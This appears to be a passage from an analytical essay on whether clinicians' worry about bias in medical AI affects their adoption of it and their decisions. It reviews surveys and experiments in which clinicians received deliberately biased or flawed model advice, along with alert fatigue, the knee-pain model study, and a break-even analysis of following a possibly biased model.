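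The difference between "biased" (3.3) and "unfair" (4.0) is harder to explain, because the same people agreed that results biased against a social group are unfair to it. "Unfair" may be the stronger word. Some respondents may also think a bias is harmless once users know about it. One interviewee said that with a known bias "you're gonna automatically correct for that". This is optimistic, because users would also need to know how large the bias is.

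With only nineteen respondents and the spread that Xu and Babaian report, each average could easily be off by half a point. Among the statements about behaviour, only the ratings for avoiding unfair algorithms and for treating results as recommendations are clearly on one side of neutral. The other three could reflect no leaning. The respondents had also just studied the subject together, so some of their answers may repeat the course. They showed striking agreement in rating biased training data (4.6) and distribution shift (4.5) as causes of bias.

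In Xu and Babaian's survey, opinions differed between jobs on two points. Clinicians were less willing than the others to tolerate bias even in low-stakes uses, such as predicting patient satisfaction. The four administrators were less inclined than everyone else to treat an algorithm's results as only recommendations (3.25 against 4.7). Xu and Babaian conclude that administrators are less likely to accept flawed or biased algorithms, but their reported results don't show this.

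They also conclude that bias may lower perceived fairness and so affect adoption, as the framework predicts. They compared average ratings by age, sex and job, but did not test whether the people who saw more unfairness were also the ones who wanted to avoid the algorithm, so that link remains an assumption.

The interviews give a better idea of how reluctance arises at work. One interviewee's hospital had installed a tool that recommends whether a patient can go home or needs a rehabilitation facility. It did not take the patient's home into account, so it might recommend sending home someone with 30 steps to the front door. The interviewee suspected that the tool came from somewhere like Florida, where many houses have one floor and no steps. The interviewee worried about accuracy after seeing the tool fail, and the worry concerned a difference between places rather than social groups.

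Opacity mattered most to a chief medical informatics officer, a physician who decides which software a hospital adopts. This interviewee thought few colleagues were asking how to test a tool for bias, and gave this as a reason the hospital was not installing many tools that make clinical recommendations. Vendors did not have to disclose much about their training data, though new federal rules were about to require more. One person's doubts about bias kept the tools from every clinician in that hospital, including those who had no such doubts, and a questionnaire sent to the ward staff would not have shown this.

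Doctors and nurses in the interviews mostly handled their doubts by giving the tool less weight. An emergency physician said of a score that rates how ill patients are, "We use that as a guide, but we don't rely on it." Clinicians who use a score as a guide still rely on it if it ever changes a decision, so such statements don't show how much influence the score had.

### What the questionnaire models measure

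Larger studies test the links with structural equation modelling. Researchers ask several questions about each attitude, combine the answers into scores, and estimate how strongly each score predicts the next in a chain they specified in advance. A link of 0.20 means that a score one standard deviation higher on the first measure predicts a score 0.20 standard deviations higher, on average, on the second, with the other measures in the model held constant.

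Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, come closest to testing the whole chain from fairness to acceptance. In their survey of 697 people in China, concern about fairness and access predicted higher perceived risk of medical AI (0.196), higher perceived risk predicted lower trust (−0.240), and higher trust predicted greater acceptance (0.395). Each link was statistically significant, which seems to support the idea that worry about bias reduces acceptance.

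The effect along the whole chain is tiny, however, because the effects of its links are multiplied together. Adding up every path in the model from fairness concern to acceptance gives about −0.02, so a person with much greater concern would be expected to accept medical AI about as readily as anyone else. The simple correlation between fairness concern and acceptance was also close to zero, but positive (0.049). A general tendency to trust medical AI predicted trust far more strongly (0.555) than perceived risk did.

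The respondents were also members of the public, recruited mostly through social media. They were thinking about their own care, not about relying on a model to treat someone else. The fairness questions mixed two worries, that AI discriminates and that some people won't have access to it.

Perceived bias has a larger effect in a study of chatbots, though again not among clinicians. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. They wrote new questions on perceived bias, such as whether the chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about the user's culture, gender or sexual orientation. Higher perceived bias predicted slightly lower trust (−0.111) and clearly lower perceived benefits (−0.297) and, through both, less frequent use (−0.180).

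Perceived benefits accounted for about four-fifths of that effect and trust for only a fifth. People who thought the chatbot biased seem to have used it less mainly because they found it less helpful, which resembles the worry about accuracy more than a loss of trust. The link to trust was significant only in Italy and Spain, and was close to zero in Britain and the United States and in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The survey may understate the effect of bias because the analysis included only current users, which left out anyone who had given up on chatbots because of their bias.

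In *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026) modeled acceptance of AI among 182 practitioners, including 71 nurses and 33 physicians. Perceived risk predicted slightly lower acceptance (−0.140), while trust predicted much higher acceptance (0.452). But the researchers measured risk in general and, in their conclusions, associate it with privacy, security and reliability. Bias is unlikely to have been prominent in these answers, because when asked whether AI outputs are free of biases, 41% of the practitioners said yes, 42% did not know, and only 17% correctly said no.

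Alsalloum's team modeled trust in AI as lowering perceived risk, while Gu and Zhang modeled perceived risk as lowering trust. Both found a significant negative link, but they would have found one whichever direction was true, because each team surveyed people at a single point in time. The same problem applies to bias. A doctor may distrust AI because she thinks it is biased, or she may dislike AI for other reasons and so readily believe that it is biased.

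Studies of physicians alone often leave bias out. The largest is *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* (2026), which surveyed 4,024 respondents in early 2024. Its introduction lists algorithmic bias among the key barriers to adoption, but none of its five predictors measures bias, fairness, risk or trust. The predictors were expected gains in efficiency, ease of use, social influence, institutional support, and benefits for patients, and together they explained 21.6% of the variation in willingness to use AI. More than 90% of the physicians were willing, which left little variation to explain, so worry about bias might have added nothing even if the study had measured it.

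In *How physicians embrace AI*, Cicin and Gürkan (2026) surveyed 414 Turkish physicians and found that trust linked their views of a tool's usefulness and ease of use to their intention to use it. The survey did not measure perceived bias. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice*, the predictors of orthopaedic doctors' attitudes are usefulness, ease of use, trust, digital skills and perceived advantages, and perceived bias is not among them.

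The omission probably comes from the theories these teams used. Several of them built on the Technology Acceptance Model, which dates from 1989 and explains the use of computer systems mainly by how useful and how easy people find them. Researchers who adapt its standard questions get a reliable questionnaire, but one that doesn't cover the possibility that a tool works well for some patients and badly for others. Such models can show that trust matters to physicians, but not whether worry about bias lowers it.

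### Emergency physicians who would use the tool anyway

Interviews about a real tool suggest that worry about bias can have little effect. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, Casey, Reed and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments that had tried out the tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. The tool estimates the risk that a patient with acute heart failure will die or suffer another serious event within 30 days, gathers the relevant records in one place, and recommends treatment. The underlying model uses more than 60 variables, including social and demographic ones.

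The researchers interviewed seven physicians for about 50 minutes each while they worked through a sample case. They then surveyed all 76 full-time physicians in the departments, and 51 replied. A few physicians raised the possibility of bias in machine learning models, but none said that it would stop them using the tool. In the survey, 94% agreed that the tool would improve patients' outcomes.

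The physicians had a reason to think about bias. Of the 703 patients who triggered the tool's prompt during the three-month trial, 37% were Black and 30% White, so a model that worked poorly for Black patients would have affected many of them. Their complaints, however, were mostly practical. Only 41% of the physicians surveyed found the tool easy to locate in the records system, and some of those interviewed thought that cardiologists should be the ones to start long-term heart medication. Only 31 of the 51 physicians had used the tool.

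Trust in people seems to have made up for what the physicians didn't know about the model. Several mentioned confidence in the department's leaders, and some said knowing the researchers made them more comfortable. One physician didn't need more information "because of where it came from". The tool's developers were colleagues, so the physicians could reasonably expect them to care about the same patients and to listen to complaints. Such trust may be well placed, but it isn't evidence that the model works equally well for Black and White patients, since well-meaning developers can train a model on a bad label.

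The setting also limits how far the finding applies. The interviewers included physicians who knew the participants professionally, and people may hesitate to tell a colleague that they would refuse to use the colleague's work. All seven interviewees had used the tool, so the interviews missed anyone who had avoided it because of bias. And a doctor who says that bias wouldn't stop her from using a tool may still give its score less weight for some patients. The interviews do show that clinicians can know about bias, have a model in front of them that might be biased, and not treat that as a reason to refuse it.

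### Judging a biased machine and a biased person

Psychologists' comparisons of how people react to biased algorithms and biased humans help to explain why people can worry about bias without refusing to use an algorithm. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

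If clinicians react in the same way, a biased model will trouble them less than a biased colleague would, even if it harms the same patients to the same degree. The feeling of taking part in an injustice would then be a weak motive for refusing to use the model. The study also found that a company got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality between men and women than when its employees did.

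People also notice bias more readily in an algorithm than in themselves. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge had participants make judgements that a person's race, sex or age could influence, such as rating rental listings, and then assess how biased the decisions were. Participants saw more bias when they believed the decisions came from an algorithm trained on their own choices than when they believed the decisions were their own, even if the decisions were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other participants. They were also more willing to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm.

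The two findings are compatible because one concerns how angry people are about a bias they already know of, and the other concerns whether they notice it. In the diagnostic example, a clinician might suspect that the model does badly with one group of patients and overlook that she does too. She would then compare the model's 65% with her usual 78% instead of her true 73% for that group. As a result, she would stop following the model when p reached 0.35, although she should follow it until 0.6.

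None of this research tested clinicians. Bigman's participants came from online samples and included a group of technology workers, and Celiktutan's were also online participants. Doctors' professional duty might make them angrier about a biased model than these participants were, and years of seeing their own mistakes might make them more aware of their own bias. But busy doctors who believe they treat everyone alike might be just as unaware of it. The experiments measured outrage, perceived bias and corrections to simple ratings, and no participant had to make a decision about a patient with a model's advice available.

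## What clinicians do when the model is in fact biased

Worry about bias protects patients only if it changes what clinicians do with a biased model's advice. They have to doubt the advice that is wrong for a particular patient and correct it in the right direction. The most direct test would be to ask clinicians how much they worry about bias and then watch how they handle a biased model. Researchers don't seem to have run this test, but several teams have given clinicians biased or faulty advice about test cases and recorded how far the clinicians followed it.

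### Models that overdiagnosed older and heavier patients

In the best-known of these experiments, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) can cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

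The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the trial's design. Each clinician read nine cases, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each of the three diseases was present. The first two cases came without AI and set a baseline, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. According to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, the model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. The scores came from a sound model in three of the six AI cases and from a model biased on one of the diseases in the other three.

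The researchers built in these biases on purpose. One model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. A third was biased on COPD. The researchers didn't warn the clinicians, because they wanted to see whether the clinicians would notice the problem themselves. As a clue, a random half of the clinicians saw a heatmap over the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the prediction.

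| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the sound model raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it, because clinicians accepted false diagnoses. The heatmaps should have revealed the bias, since for patients over 80 they highlighted low bone density, which comes with age and has no bearing on pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. Accuracy was about two points higher with the heatmaps, a difference that Healthcare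 Dive reports as not statistically significant.

If one in ten of a hospital's patients belonged to the affected group, clinicians using such a model would become 11.3 points less accurate for that group and 2.9 points more accurate for everyone else. Their overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, which would conceal the harm to the affected group.

The experiment shows less about clinicians who worry about bias than it first appears to, because most of the participants may not have been worried. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics. In the UCLA survey, which ran at about the same time, most academic physicians selected that risk from a list of possible concerns. The two groups differed, but so did the questions, and a list suggests concerns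 to people who would not have raised them. Clinicians who select a concern on a questionnaire may not be thinking about it when they read an X-ray. It would be more useful to know whether the third who did know about bias lost less accuracy.

Public discussion of biased AI also doesn't focus on age or weight. A clinician alert to racial bias might have looked for it and found nothing wrong.

A later experiment by many of the same researchers helps to separate bias from plain error. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine states to choose treatments for nine cases of the same condition. The researchers selected predictions that were mostly wrong for the individual patient, without building in a rule about any group. Clinicians chose correctly in 62% of these decisions when working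 alone and in 50% when shown the wrong prediction.

The 12-point loss is close to the 11.3-point loss from biased advice in the first experiment. The two studies used different cases and measured different decisions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clinicians handled a systematic error much as they handled an ordinary one, and that the consistency of the bias did not help them notice it. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points, and physicians lost 10. Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before lost 9 points, and those who had not lost 12. The team did not test these subgroup differences for significance.

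### Biased advice as an order or a flag

None of the Michigan models had a racial bias, but Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) built one that did for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. In 2021 they showed 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians could send medical help or call the police, and the instructions advised calling the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

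One group of clinicians decided without advice. The other four saw advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had trained further. Two of these groups got a version that suggested police much more often for Black or Muslim men, and two got a version that treated all the men alike. Some clinicians read the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw no instruction, only a flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

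The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that clinicians called the police equally often for both groups of men. If they called the police for 30% of White men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of Black men. The last column compares how often clinicians called the police when the model advised it with how often they called when it did not.

| Advice to clinicians | Black men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men of no stated religion | Effect of the model advising police |
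|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Fair model, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74* |
| Biased model, instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 2.82* |
| Fair model, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57* |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

\* Statistically significant.

Without advice, clinicians treated the men about equally. With instructions from the biased model, they called the police more often for Black and for Muslim men, even though every summary stated the man's race. A parallel group of 516 people without clinical training did much the same. Clinicians followed the biased model's instructions as closely as the fair model's.

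Biased flags had no such effect, and Adam and colleagues conclude that wording can protect decisions from a biased model. Their evidence is uneven. For Black men, chance could explain the difference between the ratios under instructions and under flags (1.54 and 1.12), because the confidence intervals are wide. The differences for Muslim men, and in how closely clinicians followed the model overall, are too large for chance to explain.

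Clinicians also followed the fair model's flags less than its instructions, so flags weakened good advice too. And they may have ignored the biased model's flags for a reason unrelated to race. That model suggested police more often overall, and Adam's team thinks clinicians may have found so many police calls unreasonable. If so, they might not have noticed the bias in a model that shifted police calls from White men to Black men without raising the total. Choosing between an ambulance and the police is also quite different from making an ordinary diagnosis, though it resembles hospital decisions about restraints and security guards.

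### Sound advice for different patients

Even if a model is fair, clinicians may apply its advice unequally. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 US physicians in general specialties. Each watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a morning walk. The script was the same, but 25 physicians saw a White man and 25 saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions on urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. For two questions the advice was a prepared text, and for the other two the physicians could ask the chatbot anything.

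The AI advice raised average scores from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 points for each. Much of the gain came from the first question, on which only 12% had initially chosen the right answer (aspirin and referral to the emergency department). The paper concludes that AI advice can improve decisions while keeping care equitable.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions did not change with the patient's race or sex, so the physicians never used a biased model. With a single case and 25 physicians per patient, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the patients in how physicians responded to the advice. The gap between the two patients barely changed, from 16 points before the advice to 15 after. It favoured the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with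 the same videos had found bias among physicians. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over a video link.

In dermatology, a fair model widened a gap in diagnostic accuracy between skin tones. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care doctors and other physicians from 39 countries. They showed the doctors photographs from a set of 364 that covered 46 skin diseases and was spread almost evenly across skin tones. Each doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses. If the model suggested a different one, the doctor could add it to the list, put it first or ignore it.

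Before seeing the model's suggestions, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of images, and primary care doctors did so for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin. The model's first guess was right 47% of the time, at a similar rate for every skin tone. Its help raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first diagnosis from 27% to 36% on the eight most common diseases in the set, and that of primary care doctors from 13% to 22%.

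Primary care doctors' accuracy improved less on dark skin, so their gap between light and dark skin grew by about five points. Dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. A possible explanation, according to Groh's team, is that a suggestion helps only if the doctor can judge whether it fits, and generalists may know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. A hospital that tested this model without doctors would find no bias, but using it in its general clinics could make diagnosis there less equal, though more accurate overall.

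Wrong suggestions did little harm in this experiment. They lowered the accuracy of first diagnoses by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and doctors swapped a correct first diagnosis for a wrong suggestion in under 2% of cases. Three features of the experiment may have protected the doctors. They committed to a diagnosis before they saw the model's, the instructions said that the model was "not perfectly accurate", and they learned the right answer after each image. The Michigan clinicians had no such feedback. But the skin experiment also left little room for harm, because the doctors' first diagnoses were right only 13% or 27% of the time, so they seldom had a correct answer to abandon.

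### Physicians and language models since 2025

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly use language models and deliberate errors rather than biased advice, so they show how carefully physicians check a fluent answer. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases with access to the AI's suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial ran from June to August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

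Physicians who received flawed AI suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those who received accurate ones averaged 84.9%. Only half the cases had errors, so if both groups did equally well on the others, each flawed suggestion lowered the score on its case by about 23 points. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The AI suggested a fatal nerve disease and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never been given. All the physicians had taken a course that trained them to doubt the tool, but flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. As Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much the course helped because everyone took it.

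Digital Health Insights reports a similar result from a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, in which doctors leaned towards the AI's judgement even when they saw results that contradicted it.

An October 2026 randomised study of internal medicine faculty bears more directly on whether physicians discount advice because it comes from AI. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed they came from (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026). If concern about AI, whether over bias or anything else, made these physicians generally discount its advice, they should have adopted recommendations less often when they believed they came from AI.

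The physicians may still have worried about bias, since someone who thinks that models inherit doctors' prejudices has no obvious reason to prefer a doctor's advice. The equal rates also do not mean that the physicians over-relied on AI, because taking good advice from either source is sensible. But the finding makes it doubtful that general suspicion, at the level common among academic physicians in 2026, would have kept them from following a biased recommendation.

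### Why worry is a poor detector

To correct a biased score, a clinician needs to know which group the bias affects, which way the score errs and by roughly how much. A clinician who knows only that AI can be biased knows none of these. The fear that models repeat past neglect is mainly a fear of underdiagnosis, as with women whose heart failure went unrecorded, but Jabbour's models overdiagnosed. A clinician who suspected that AI underrates illness in older people, and adjusted for it, would have raised a pneumonia score that was already too high.

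A clinician is also unlikely to learn from her own patients whether a model is biased. Suppose she suspects that a model with 85% accuracy is right only 65% of the time for one group. Even if she knew the true diagnosis in every case, she would need roughly 30 patients from that group to have a good chance (about 80%) of telling a real shortfall of that size from bad luck. For a shortfall of five points, she would need about 350. Few clinicians see that many patients from one minority group with the same problem, and fewer hear how each case turned out. The recorded diagnosis may not help either, since it may come from a colleague who followed the same model.

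A single biased output usually looks reasonable. Pneumonia is common in people over 80, and obesity does raise the risk of heart failure, so a high score for such a patient isn't alarming. Biases that exaggerate a real pattern are therefore probably the hardest to catch. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that people tend to see AI as accurate in objective, analytical tasks, and much of medicine, including diagnosis, seems to fit that description.

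In an editorial that accompanied Jabbour's *JAMA* paper, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues warned that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably compound such errors. The clinicians in these experiments reviewed one case at a time on a screen, with no patients waiting for a bed. Real stakes, however, might make them more careful.

A model that underdiagnoses a group produces low scores and missing alerts, so a clinician who means to question the AI's advice may see nothing to question. Jabbour's 2025 experiment suggests that hiding a prediction can still affect clinicians' judgment. For 134 of the clinicians, the software hid the predictions that the researchers had picked out as mostly wrong and showed a message saying that the model deferred to them. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction might or might not mean disease and that they should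 judge for themselves.

When the software withheld its prediction, clinicians failed to treat a disease that was present in 42% of cases, about the same as when they saw the wrong prediction (41%) and more than when they worked without AI (31%). Overtreatment returned to its normal level. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean no disease, or that the predictions still on display drew their attention to other causes. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among experienced users. If a missing prediction sways clinicians even after an explicit explanation, an alert that never fires for a sick patient probably sways them too.

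### Alerts that staff learn to ignore

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a model's warnings about one group even when the warnings are right. This would most likely start with false alarms, which made up most of the sepsis alerts in the Boston data. If false alarms are more common in one group, staff may learn that alerts for those patients are seldom worth checking, without ever thinking about bias.

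In a hypothetical hospital, a sepsis model catches 20 of 30 cases in each of two patient groups, A and B, but raises three times as many false alarms in group B. Staff respond to every alert in group A but to only half of those in group B, because the false alarms have worn them down.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 30 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 20 | 20 |
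| False alerts | 120 | 380 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1 in 7 | 1 in 20 |
| Correct alerts that staff act on | 20 | 10 |

The model's sensitivity is 67% for both groups, so an audit that compared only sensitivity would pass it. But patients in group B get half the benefit. Staff's dismissals of group B alerts are understandable, and in a narrow sense their trust is calibrated, because those alerts really are less likely to be correct. But a missed case of sepsis is equally dangerous in both groups. The remedy is to reduce false alarms in group B, and detecting the problem requires counting false alarms by group.

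None of the experiments tested whether staff learn to ignore a biased model's alerts for the group it flags too often. Jabbour's clinicians saw only three biased cases and got no feedback, so they had no chance to grow tired of false pneumonia warnings in old people, as a ward team might after a few months. The closest evidence is from Adam's study, where clinicians disregarded flags from the model that flagged too many calls, but did so for men of every race and religion. The claim that staff already ignore alerts for Black patients should count as a hypothesis unless a hospital's records show that staff act less often on Black patients' alerts than on White patients' alerts at the same score. The records would also have to show how often each group's alerts were correct.

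Clinicians could neglect a model in the same way because they perceive it as biased, even if it raises no false alarms. A doctor who has heard that a risk score is "racially biased" might give it less weight for her Black patients, even when the score is high. The product in Obermeyer's study underrated illness in Black patients, so discounting its high scores would have led her to underrate their illness further.

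## Whether withholding trust is justified

Suspicion of a model can harm the very patients a clinician wants to protect, but some models deserve it. The usual case for distrust has three premises:

1. The model learned from human decisions that were biased against some group of patients.
2. A model that learns from biased decisions repeats the bias.
3. Clinicians should not rely on a biased tool.

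If all three premises are true, clinicians should not rely on the model. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

### What the model learned from

Whether a model was trained on biased decisions depends mostly on its label, the outcome it learns to predict. Clinicians' decisions shape sepsis labels heavily and mammography labels much less, while the cost label in Obermeyer's study reflected both clinicians' decisions and patients' difficulty getting to a clinic. The premise that biased decisions went into the model can therefore be true of one product and false of another in the same hospital, so a clinician can't assume it holds for "AI" in general. She also needs some reason to think the decisions were biased against a group, since staff can judge badly without favoring anyone.

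Models can learn the biases of the people who label their training data. Roller and colleagues studied a model that learned to sort patients by urgency from labels assigned by staff in a German emergency department. Staff are known to overestimate the urgency of children's cases and underestimate that of patients with heart or breathing symptoms. The model's performance differed most from its average in children and the elderly, which Roller's team attributes partly to the staff's rating habits.

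But a model can learn from biased decisions without repeating them. In the invented heart-failure example, the model given only physical signs flagged all 200 patients, including the 50 whom doctors had missed. Developers can also take the label from someone other than the clinician, which can make a large difference, as a study of knee pain shows.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades did not explain

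Osteoarthritis is a breakdown of the cartilage and bone in a joint. Black patients in the United States report far more knee pain from it than White patients, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare people whose X-rays show the same grade of damage. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that the standard grades, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations, miss some of the damage that causes pain. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can help only with a problem in the knee.

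Emma Pierson, then a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues including Obermeyer tested the two explanations in a study published in January 2021. They had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 American patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a model on the X-rays of 2,877 patients to predict how much pain each patient reported, without using the radiologists' grades. Developers rarely use patients' reported pain as the label. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find.

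The researchers then tested the model on the other 1,295 patients. Black patients in this group scored 10.6 points worse than the non-Black patients on a 100-point pain scale, and the median Black patient was in more pain than three-quarters of them. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it to 6.1.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the model |
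|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and all others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The model's score predicted pain even among patients of the same race, so the model did more than recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them, which alone would have appeared to explain the gap. A version that the researchers trained without any Black patients gives stronger evidence, because it could not have learned to connect being Black with pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, or roughly a fifth of it. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grades, which supports concerns about who is in the training data.

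Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that looks badly damaged on an X-ray, so the choice of how to measure damage could affect who gets an operation. When Pierson's team simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified under the radiologists' grades and 22% under the model's score. The study does not report any surgeon using the model this way, and the team could not identify which features of the knee it responds to. The model's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

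The knee model undermines the inference that a model built on data from an unequal health system must be unequal too. A doctor who distrusted the model for that reason and used the standard grade instead would have chosen the measure that served Black patients worse. Clinicians make this inference more often than they apply the stricter rule that biased decisions produce biased models. The knee model is not an exception to that rule, because it never learned from the radiologists' decisions.

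### The clinician as the alternative

Even a biased model can be the better choice, because a clinician who rejects it usually falls back on her own judgement. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein compare algorithms with human judgement more generally. They argue that people who discriminate often don't know it or won't admit it, and that nobody can make a person decide the same case again with one fact changed. With an algorithm, an investigator can find out what its makers trained it to predict, examine the data, and run the same case again with a different race.

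Only people with access to the product and its data, such as Obermeyer's team, have this advantage. A doctor on the ward usually has neither, so the model may be as opaque to her as a colleague.

Anyone who does have access should judge human and machine decisions by the same standard. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose one that applies to both. They count a disparity as unjustified if the decisions favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended it or considered group membership. Their example is hiring. A medical version would compare the treatment of equally ill patients, which is difficult because the record of who is ill often comes from the clinicians being assessed.

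Comparing the model with the clinician's own accuracy in the affected group changes the break-even point a great deal. In the earlier example, the model was right in 85% of cases, with a suspected shortfall of 20 points for one group. A clinician who was right 78% of the time did better to follow it as long as p, the probability of that bias, was below 0.35. Suppose that she too does worse with this group and is right only 70% of the time. If she ignores the model, she loses 15 correct diagnoses per 100 patients if it is unbiased and gains five if it is biased. She now does better to follow the model as long as p is below 0.75.

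| Clinician's accuracy for the group | Follow the model if p is below |
|---|---|
| 78% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.75 |
| 65% or less | Any value |

The sceptic's premise makes the lower rows more likely. If doctors' decisions were biased enough to spoil the training data, their decisions about the next patient are probably biased too. A model that copied them exactly would be equally biased, so refusing it would not protect the patient. Refusal helps only if the model is worse for this group than the clinician is. Small samples, shortcut learning and use in unfamiliar hospitals can make it worse, so they are a stronger reason for distrust than inherited prejudice, which gets most of the attention.

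A clinician may be fairer than the colleagues whose records trained the model. A model that copies her judgments is also a poor second opinion, because it misses the same patients she does.

A clinician can follow a model without trusting it. If the clinician in the example is right 70% of the time and puts p at 0.7, she should expect the model to be right for 71% of these patients. That gives her a slight reason to prefer its answer to her own, but because she should still expect it to be wrong for 29% of them, she also has a very good reason to order another test.

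### Harms that the comparison misses

The sceptic's best reply is that the calculation covers one clinician and one patient, while some of a biased model's effects appear only across many hospitals and over years.

The most obvious difference between a biased model and a biased doctor is scale. The Epic sepsis model runs in hundreds of hospitals, so its errors can affect far more patients than one doctor's can. A shared model also makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose that each doctor has a 40% chance of missing heart failure in a given woman, and that doctors' mistakes are unrelated. After she has seen two doctors, the chance that her illness is still undiagnosed is 16%, and after three it is about 6%. If all the doctors follow the same model and it misses her illness, seeing more of them won't help. Real doctors' mistakes do overlap, since they learn from the same textbooks, and laboratories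 widely applied the kidney equation's multiplier for Black patients without using machine learning. But when doctors all follow one model, they lose the variation that remains in their judgments.

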